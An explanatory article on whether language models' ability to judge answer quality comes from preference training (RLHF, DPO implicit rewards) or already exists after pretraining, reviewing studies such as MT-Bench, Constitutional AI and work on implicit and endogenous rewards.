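# Whether language models learn to judge quality from preference training or can be prompted to do it

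## How language models are used as judges, and how they are trained before that

LLM-as-a-judge means having a large language model (LLM) grade or compare answers written by language models. For example, a developer comparing a new chatbot with an old one can put the same questions to both and ask a third model to pick the better answer in each pair. Human raters did this work first, and their verdicts are still the standard, but human rating is slow and expensive. According to Wolfe's *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, running AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, with a model as judge takes under three minutes and costs less than $10, while human annotation can take weeks.

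In the simplest case, a developer describes the judging task in a prompt and doesn't train the model for it. A strong model's verdicts then agree with human verdicts about as often as people agree with each other. But the model has already gone through several different kinds of training, and researchers disagree about which of them the ability to judge comes from.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

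A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it web pages. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

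Base models continue a prompt rather than answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

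That further training is called post-training, and a base model that has been through it is called an instruct model. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the model trained on these demonstrations. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on different text, and in current practice only the answer's tokens count towards the training signal.

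Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers but no bad ones to compare them with. Comparisons first appear in the next step, preference training, so that is the obvious place to look when asking whether post-training teaches a model which of two answers is better.

### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people liked better. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs.

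Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time. A score has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only the difference, so adding ten points to both scores would not change this prediction.

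Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. If the labeler preferred A, the loss in this example is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeler preferred B, it is −ln 0.18, or 1.70, and training adjusts the weights much more strongly to move B's score above A's.

In the last step of RLHF, the model from supervised fine-tuning writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point.

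The newer form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with a simple classification-style loss on the pairs (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with r replaced by an implicit reward computed from the model's own token probabilities.

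RLHF produces two models. The reward model is built to judge answers, while the chat model is trained only to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Much of the dispute is about whether learning to write preferred answers also makes a model better at recognising them.

Preference training clearly changes what models write. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models have 175 billion parameters. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. So prompting recovered only some of what the training had added. This comparison tested the models' writing rather than their judging.

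Many developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. An instruct model of 2026 has usually had all of these kinds of training, so studying one is a poor way to find out what any single kind contributed.

### Four ways to get a verdict

A judge may score one answer or compare two, with or without a correct reference answer. Comparing pairs makes small differences easier to catch, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs). Scoring answers one at a time takes less computation but is less stable, because the judge has to apply the same scale to every answer.

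The most familiar kind of verdict is a written comparison. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, lists criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, and calls for a short explanation followed by a letter for the better answer or for a tie. The model can also write a score on a scale. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. Some prompts combine the two, such as one in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that calls for a comparison and then a rating from 1 to 9 for each answer.

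Both of these depend on the model following the prompt, including the format of the last line, because no verdict can be collected if the output rambles.

The third way reads the verdict off before the model writes anything. The prompt ends at the point where the verdict should come, and the researcher looks up the probability of each possible verdict token. For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the share

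p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO))

where q(YES) is the total probability of all tokens that amount to a yes ("Yes", "YES" and so on) and q(NO) is the same for no. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.48 and the no tokens 0.12, p(YES) is 0.8, and the remaining 0.40, which went to irrelevant tokens, drops out. This number holds more information than the printed word. A model at 0.55 and a model at 0.95 will both usually print "Yes", but only the probability shows that the first was close to a coin toss.

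The fourth way is to compare how likely the model finds each response, without asking it for a judgment. The researcher gives the model the original prompt followed by a finished response, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response. The researcher does this for two responses and takes the likelier one as the winner. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) distinguishes this probability-based judging from output-based judging, where the score comes from the text the model writes. Each additional token can only lower the sum, so long responses tend to lose unless the researcher averages over tokens or compares responses of equal length. Likelihood also measures how expected a text is, which need not match how good it is, so a common error can score higher than an unfamiliar true statement.

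These last two methods matter most for the question of where judgement comes from, because they work on base models. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast from a base model alone how well it would do after post-training. A base model generally cannot follow requests, so they could not judge it by its own answers. They tested whether it gives the higher probability to the better of two ready-made responses. Each test item presents the two responses as options A and B in random order, after two worked examples, one where A is the right choice and one where B is. The base model only has to continue this pattern, as pretraining prepared it to do, rather than follow an instruction.

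Anthropic's early work on Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many human labels with a model's verdicts, could end the prompt with "The answer is:" and check whether A or B had the higher probability. Lambert notes that comparing letter probabilities remains more common for base models, which have only been pretrained, and that predicting a letter is far simpler than giving high probability to a whole answer. A base model may therefore do well on one test and badly on the other, so a report that a base model "can judge" is hard to interpret unless it states the method.

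### The MT-Bench study

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, released in June 2023, made prompted judges respectable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories from writing to mathematics. Each question had a follow-up, such as rewriting a travel blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and then OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers. The people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a contradictory result counted as a tie.

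On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater in 85% of cases, and two human raters agreed with each other in 81%. These well-known figures leave out ties. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, where random verdicts would reach 33%. Leaving out ties removes about a third of the votes, presumably the hard ones. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than with GPT-4 (67% against 66%). It is fair to conclude from these results that GPT-4 judges as well as another person, but not that it judges better than people.

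Agreement also depends on how far apart the competing models are. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the models included LLaMA-13B, a base model whose output often barely answered the question. A second test used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models on their own questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched the visitors' choices 87% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Claude came close at 83% and 84%, though they gave far fewer clear verdicts.

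Zheng and colleagues suggest trying language models as judges because the models have often been trained with RLHF and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". Wolfe likewise finds the judges' accuracy unsurprising, given how much human preference data the models are trained on. This explanation is plausible, but the agreement figures do not test it because all the judges in that comparison were instruct models. The study's one base model was used only to generate answers for others to judge.

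### Judges in 2026

*JudgeBench* (2024) compares the three kinds of judge now in use. A prompted judge is a model that is only asked for a verdict, a trained judge has been fine-tuned on judging data, and a reward model scores each answer on its own. All three are usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer labelled better, with 50% as chance. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from five benchmarks. The best reward model scored 69%, and the best prompted judge, Claude 3.5, scored 68%.

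Benchmarks for open-ended answers still rely on prompted judges, but much of the judging now happens during training. Developers use a model's verdicts in place of human labels to build preference data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning. When a question has no checkable answer, they often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest objects for a museum exhibition, with criteria ranging from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to engaging language. Experts have written such rubrics for whole benchmarks, including HealthBench for medical advice and PRBench for law and finance, and *Rubricon* (2026) uses these expert rubrics to check model-generated ones.

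According to Lambert, the leading models have been trained extensively to judge, because the laboratories need this ability themselves and their customers use it constantly. A commercial model that judges well from a prompt alone may therefore do so because of that training. To study where the ability comes from, researchers have to rely mainly on base models and on models whose training history they know or control.

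The question, then, is whether a language model learns to tell better answers from worse through preference training, or whether it can already do so after pretraining and needs only a suitable prompt. There are three answers in circulation:

- Preference training makes the judge: the comparisons teach the model what people count as better, and no prompt can replace them.
- Pretraining already contains the judge: a base model can tell good answers from bad, and a prompt is enough to bring this out, which researchers call elicitation.
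- Post-training teaches the model to use judgement it already has: the knowledge comes from pretraining, but the model applies it reliably on request only after further training.

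## The case that preference training makes a model a judge

People who hold this view tend to state it in passing. Zheng and colleagues do so in a remark about RLHF and human alignment, and Wolfe writes that the judges' accuracy "should come as no surprise". Neither develops the idea, but there is a serious argument for it.

Part of the argument is that models see comparisons of answers only in preference training, since web text rarely states which of two replies to a question people would like better. Zheng and colleagues also note that knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, barely distinguish base models from chat models, although people strongly prefer the chat models. The training that follows the base model therefore seems to add something about human taste that multiple-choice questions don't measure. It is less clear whether comparisons added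 it, because the chat model in their example, Vicuna-13B, is a LLaMA base model fine-tuned on conversations rather than comparisons.

### A reward function inside the model

The stronger part of the argument is mathematical and comes from *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

The last step of RLHF trains a model to write high-scoring answers without moving far from where it started. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) the same probability under the frozen starting model, and r(x, y) the reward. The training objective is then

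maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over the answers the model writes to them. The KL term is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those same answers, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

Suppose the training succeeds completely. The best possible model is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

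The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. If we call the resulting model π_opt, the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Training cannot change Z(x), and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt, so no other model does better.

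Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the identity on which DPO rests:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

There is no reward model on the right-hand side, only the trained model, the starting model and Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it has the same value for two answers to the same question. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) drops out:

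P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

DPO fits this formula directly to the labeled pairs. The implicit reward is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

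The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, so it covers both kinds of preference training. If a developer trained a chat model perfectly against a reward model and then deleted the reward model, anyone with the chat model and the model it was trained from could recover how the reward model ranked answers to any prompt. By this argument, a model that has fully learned to write what people prefer also contains the rule for scoring answers.

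### Two readings that can disagree

The implicit reward differs from the likelihood of an answer. Take two answers to one prompt, with these natural-log probabilities before and after preference training:

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −42 | −31 |
| Trained model | −40 | −30 |
| Change | +2 | +1 |

With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the better answer and 0.1 for the worse one, so the probability that the better answer is preferred is σ(0.1), or about 0.52. Ranking by raw likelihood reverses the order, because the worse answer has a log-likelihood of −30 and the better one −40. The trained model is still e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to write the worse answer as the better one, down from e^11, or about 60,000, before training.

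In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of chat models, which is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a total probability as the rejected one. Four models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2 Chat, Gemma IT, Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr DPO) scored 40% to 42% on AlpacaFarm, a set of human comparisons. That is below the 50% expected by chance. Preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their total probability, but averaging over tokens raised the scores only to 53% or 54%.

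Even perfect training might not reach 100%, because the penalty ties the model to its starting point. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out what a perfectly trained model would score. If a share α of raters prefers A to B, the formula for the best possible model implies

π(A|x)/π(B|x) = π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

They computed this ceiling for a range of β. The median ceiling was 93% to 99% for raw likelihood and 73% to 98% when likelihood was averaged over tokens. The real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short.

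To see why, they ran DPO themselves on three older base models and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. Developers would normally stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. At that point in the Pythia 2.8B run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the margin grew on pairs that were already in the right order.

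In the table's example, both implicit rewards are zero before training, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At the stage shown, it is 0.64. Chen and colleagues prove that the likelihood ranking flips only once the loss falls to −ln σ(βc), where c is the starting model's log-probability lead for the worse answer. Here c is 11, so the loss must fall to 0.29. DPO can therefore cut the loss on this pair by more than half without changing which answer the model is more likely to write.

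One of their side results favours the view: fine-tuning several models on the preferred answers alone did not raise ranking accuracy significantly, as one would expect if the information lies in the comparison. Another result is harder to reconcile with it. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with the share of the model's own answers that GPT-4 judged better than a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the quality of the answers fell, so ranking answers and writing them evidently don't have to improve together.

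Defenders of the view have a good reply to the low scores, which is that raw likelihood is the wrong measure. Under the identity, the reward depends on how much a response's likelihood has changed from the starting model, so Chen and colleagues would count the pair in the table as an error even though its implicit reward is right. They acknowledge the difference, but they chose raw likelihood because developers sample text from the trained model and not from a ratio of two models. Raw likelihood is a sensible choice for predicting what a model will write, but a fair test of the mathematical argument has to use the implicit reward.

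### Implicit and explicit reward models compared

Razin, Lin and colleagues ran such a test under closely matched conditions in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They turned each of six instruct models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, into two reward models. The explicit one is an ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network produces after reading the prompt and the answer. The implicit one computes its score with the DPO formula. Both were trained with the same loss on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of compared chat answers. Both fit more than 99% of the training pairs, so any difference on new pairs comes from how they generalise. The accuracies below are averages over the six models and three training runs of each.

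| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward is real, since 64.6% is well above chance, but it captures people's preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons for the reversal on mathematics and code to future work.

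They trace the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. In a small controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers all expressed agreement ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of reward model learned this perfectly. They then tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

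A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The possible next tokens at any position share a fixed total of probability. When training makes "yes" more likely, it takes probability away from the alternatives, including other words for yes. Making "no" less likely likewise frees probability for "nope". The explicit reward doesn't have this problem because it depends on the hidden representation, which is similar for answers that mean similar things.

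The effect also appeared beyond toy answers, in a second experiment with training pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. On mathematics pairs from a different benchmark, the explicit reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, which is close to chance.

A DPO model's implicit reward can be much better than the model's own answers, which supports the case that preference training makes a model a judge. Razin and colleagues found this while testing a competing explanation, that the implicit reward suffers because a DPO model has to write answers as well as score them, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles to invalid ones. These cycles are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, and they are hard to find in general but easy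 to check. On new networks the implicit reward picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward (98.0%), yet the model never wrote a valid cycle. The implicit reward can be right if training multiplies the probability of correct answers by only a modest factor, and a tiny probability stays tiny after that.

In an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found the gap in a different place, on datasets the reward models had not been trained on. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from three instruct models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, though the average gap was only 3 points and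 the largest 7. These other datasets were mostly conversations and summaries, so they may have been more like the reworded answers of Razin and colleagues than like mathematics and code. Across the studies, the implicit reward does worse when familiar kinds of content appear in unfamiliar wording.

The gap affects further training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new training data for Gemma 2B. After two further rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

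More recent released models show a difference in the same direction, though the comparison isn't a controlled experiment like the one above. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 test cases in which four answers differ in style and each prompt calls for one of them. For instance, one prompt is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation for teenagers. Tülu 3 8B after DPO, scored by its implicit reward, got 55.4% of the pairs right. The explicit reward model from the same family got 62.7%, and the best of the 24 systems got 70.0%.

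There is also a theoretical reason to expect an imperfect copy. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO recovers the true reward only if the network can represent it exactly, which it usually can't. Otherwise DPO finds the closest reward the network can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The result can reverse some preferences, and the model can even earn a lower average reward than it did before training.

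### From a stored reward to a spoken verdict

Even a perfect implicit reward would be a number that a researcher calculates from two sets of weights, those of the trained model and those of its starting point. A prompted judge has only one set. It receives a question and two finished answers, and its verdict depends on the probability of the letter A or B at the end. The DPO identity concerns the probability of an answer given a question, and implies nothing about the probability of a letter given a text that contains both answers. The identity therefore doesn't establish that training a model to produce preferred answers also teaches it to tell which answer is better when asked.

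This gap is wider in RLHF than in DPO, because in RLHF only the separate reward model learns from the comparisons. The chat model never chooses between two answers in a prompt during training. In theory, the chat model's probabilities still encode the scoring rule if training reaches the optimum, but the ranking accuracies suggest that real training stops far from it.

A model's accuracy as a judge also depends heavily on how its judgements are extracted, so a good result with one method doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Zhou and Li tested four ways of getting scores from the same weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 66.8%. The lowest figure comes from scoring answers one at a time, with ties counted as errors.

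An experiment in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) gives a hint about what DPO changes. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of the model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether its current attempt at a task is going well. They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. When the words appeared in the model's own reply, the preferred word had the highest value on this direction in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. There was no such rise when the words appeared in the user's message. The experiment wasn't about judging, and picking a word is very different from assessing an essay. But a prompted judge also reads the answers it compares in the user's message, where the experiment found no rise.

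The defenders' best reply is that the same network both writes and judges. Training a model to write more accurate and helpful answers may also improve its internal representation of accuracy and helpfulness, which a judging prompt can draw on. This transfer from writing to judging is plausible, but the DPO identity doesn't establish it. A test would give the same judging prompt to a model before and after preference training, with nothing else changed.

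They can also point out that comparisons can produce a judge when the training rewards judging. Razin and colleagues trained a third version of their models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer was correct, and it chose the better answer in 71.4% of new UltraFeedback pairs. But this version was trained specifically to give verdicts, so its result doesn't show that a chatbot becomes a judge as a by-product of learning to please people.

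The reward model itself is a product of preference training and certainly a judge. The defenders' case is strongest here, though it is unclear how much of the reward model's skill came from the comparisons. In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, Razin and colleagues also examined the hidden representations before any reward training. They fitted a single dividing boundary to the original answers and checked whether it ordered the paraphrases correctly. It did so every time with instruct models and about 97% of the time with base models, which had never had any preference training. For this distinction, the comparisons only had to pick out something the model had already learned in pretraining, although telling yes from no is far easier than telling a good answer from a mediocre one.

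## The case that pretraining already contains the judge

Predicting text well requires some knowledge of quality. The web is full of corrected mistakes, reviews and forum threads in which one user explains why another's answer is wrong. A model that can predict how such pages continue must have learned a good deal about what people consider right, useful or offensive.

The idea that a base model can already judge answers predates the popularity of LLM-as-a-judge. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic published three papers in which language models judged answers with little or no human labelling. Most of the judges were base models, so these papers are better evidence on the question than the later studies of chatbots.

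### Anthropic's early experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each item has a request and two possible replies, one better than the other. The judges were language models with up to 52 billion parameters and no preference training. They did not state a verdict. The researchers instead computed how much the request raises the probability of each reply:

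I(a, q) = log[P(a|q) / P(a)]

P(a|q) is the probability of reply a after request q, and P(a) is its probability without the request. Suppose a short reply has a log-probability of −20 with the request and −25 without it, and a long reply has −60 and −75. The short reply is much more likely, but the request raises its log-probability by only 5, compared with 15 for the long one, so the long reply scores higher. Askell and colleagues found that this measure made a significant difference on their items, where replies often differ greatly in length. The measure is the logarithm of a ratio, like the implicit reward in DPO, but both probabilities come from the same model.

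Larger models chose the better reply more often. Accuracy rose further when the prompt opened with 14 invented conversations featuring a polite and accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the models also improved on the harmlessness items. A prompt changes no weights, so it seems to have drawn out an ability the models already had. The test was small, though, and its creators did not try to separate good values from general capability, so the larger models may have done better partly because they knew more.

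Another experiment in the same paper suggests a limit to what next-token prediction can teach. Askell and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of their base models only to imitate good answers, then used each model's average log-probability per token to rank new answers. They trained other copies as reward models on pairs of good and bad answers. The two methods did about equally well when answers were either right or wrong, such as Python functions that pass or fail their tests, but the reward models did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with article summaries. Training on comparisons seems to matter more for judging taste than correctness, though the code models had already seen a lot of Python, which made imitation unusually strong on that task.

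*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) deals only with correctness. The researchers gave models a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of (A), which they called P(True). Apart from one side experiment, they used P(True) and similar tests only on pretrained models with no further training.

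In the most demanding task, a model checked its own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming exercises. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped further, mainly on questions with short answers.

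Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers the model rated 70% likely to be true were true. The examples mostly improved calibration and did less for the model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The model seems to have learned from the examples how to use the probability scale, but it already had most of that ability.

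In the side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after RLHF and found that its probabilities were badly miscalibrated. They attributed this to reinforcement learning concentrating a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Flattening all the probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected the problem on three tests. Here preference training had distorted a useful signal from pretraining.

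Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from "what humans say". A model could give a popular misconception a high P(True) because people usually assert it. People also want more from an answer than truth.

In the third paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a base model's verdicts to train a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. A model wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful output. A judge then picked the less harmful reply in each pair, guided by one of 16 written principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. In the main version, the judge was a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

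Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for A and B as training labels, which worked much better than recording only the winner. They combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm.

That is a strong result for a judge with no preference training, but the comparison favoured the new method. The crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explain a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the people who gave the older labels had probably preferred evasion. The process also involved preference training elsewhere, because an RLHF model wrote the revised answers on which the chatbot first trained. Bai and colleagues also replaced the base model with an RLHF model in a variant where the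 judge reasoned step by step before choosing, because the RLHF model typically wrote better reasoning, so only the version without reasoning is evidence about base models.

They also compared prompted models with reward models on 438 pairs, which included the earlier test items and 217 harder ones. At 52 billion parameters, reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels still outperformed the prompted models. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger prompted models considerably, and the trend suggested that even larger ones would catch up.

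### Next-token prediction as inverse reinforcement learning

These experiments found judgement in base models but did not explain why next-token prediction would produce it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a proof to explain this in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that it can be extracted without preference data.

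The proof treats writing as a series of decisions. At step h the state s_h is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action a_h is the choice of the next token. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that gets a high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain examples of expert behaviour. The inverse method is called offline when it uses only recorded examples. Here the examples are the training text, and the experts are the people who wrote it.

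Many rewards could explain the same behaviour, so the method needs an assumption about how experts choose. Li and colleagues use a standard one, that experts maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, where a constant α sets the size of the bonus. The best way to choose tokens is then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

The sum runs over every token a′ in the vocabulary. Q, the soft Q-function, is the reward for choosing token a now plus the most reward and bonus that the writer can still collect afterwards. If there were only two tokens, with Q-values of 2 and 1, and α were 1, the expert would choose the first one 73% of the time.

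A language model turns numbers into probabilities with the same formula. For each possible next token the network computes a number called a logit, and the logits take the place of Q. The match extends to the training objective. Once Li and colleagues have rewritten the inverse problem in terms of Q, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the training text, of the sum of these terms:

Q(s_h, a_h) − α log Σ exp(Q(s_h, a′)/α)

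By the formula for π, each term equals α log π(a_h|s_h), a constant times the log-probability of the token the author wrote. Next-token prediction maximises these same log-probabilities, so pretraining solves the inverse problem as a side effect, and the logits of a fully trained model are a solution for Q.

To get from Q to the reward, let V(s) stand for α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α), the total that an expert can expect from state s onwards. Q(s_h, a_h) is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so the reward is Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}). Since Q(s_h, a_h) also equals α log π(a_h|s_h) + V(s_h), this becomes

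r(s_h, a_h) = α log π(a_h|s_h) + V(s_h) − V(s_{h+1})

Adding up the rewards over a whole answer cancels nearly all the V terms, because each one in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero. For an answer y to a prompt x, what remains is

r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

Like Z(x) in DPO, V(x) depends only on the prompt and drops out of a comparison:

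r(x, A) − r(x, B) = α [log π(A|x) − log π(B|x)]

The endogenous reward ranks two answers by their total log-probability. Unlike the implicit reward in DPO, it needs no starting model for comparison, so it scores an answer by its whole probability rather than by how much that probability has changed.

### What the proof assumes about authors

A reward that explains the training text is useful only if it resembles what people want from an answer. Theorem 1 in *Generalist Reward Models* concerns this resemblance. It compares the probability that A beats B under the true reward with the same probability under the endogenous reward, and shows that they differ by at most

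αHε/2

H is the number of tokens in each answer, which the theorem assumes is the same for both. ε is the largest gap, at any token, between the log-probability that the authors' own behaviour implies and the one the model gives. The proof adds up an error of at most ε per token over both answers, then uses the fact that the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve never exceeds 1/4.

The guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. If α is 1 and ε is 0.01, the model's probability for every token is within about 1% of the authors'. The two preference probabilities can then differ by up to 0.25 for answers of 50 tokens. At 200 tokens the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. The real error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for answers of ordinary length.

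A bigger difficulty is the assumption that the people who wrote the training text wrote near-optimally for the true reward, with only the variety bonus pulling them away from the single best text. If so, probability measures quality by definition, and an answer that people are e^10 times as likely to write is better by exactly 10α. The derivation of the endogenous reward doesn't need this assumption. It works just as well for a model trained on spam, where it gives a reward under which spam scores highly. So even if every language model contains a reward function, that is no evidence that the function is any good. Its quality depends on why people wrote the text, and people on the web also write to sell things, to joke and to guess.

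Probability also depends on wording. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct answers to the same question. When a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a lower probability than a wrong answer with one standard phrasing. They therefore showed the model all the options and compared the probabilities of the letters labeling them.

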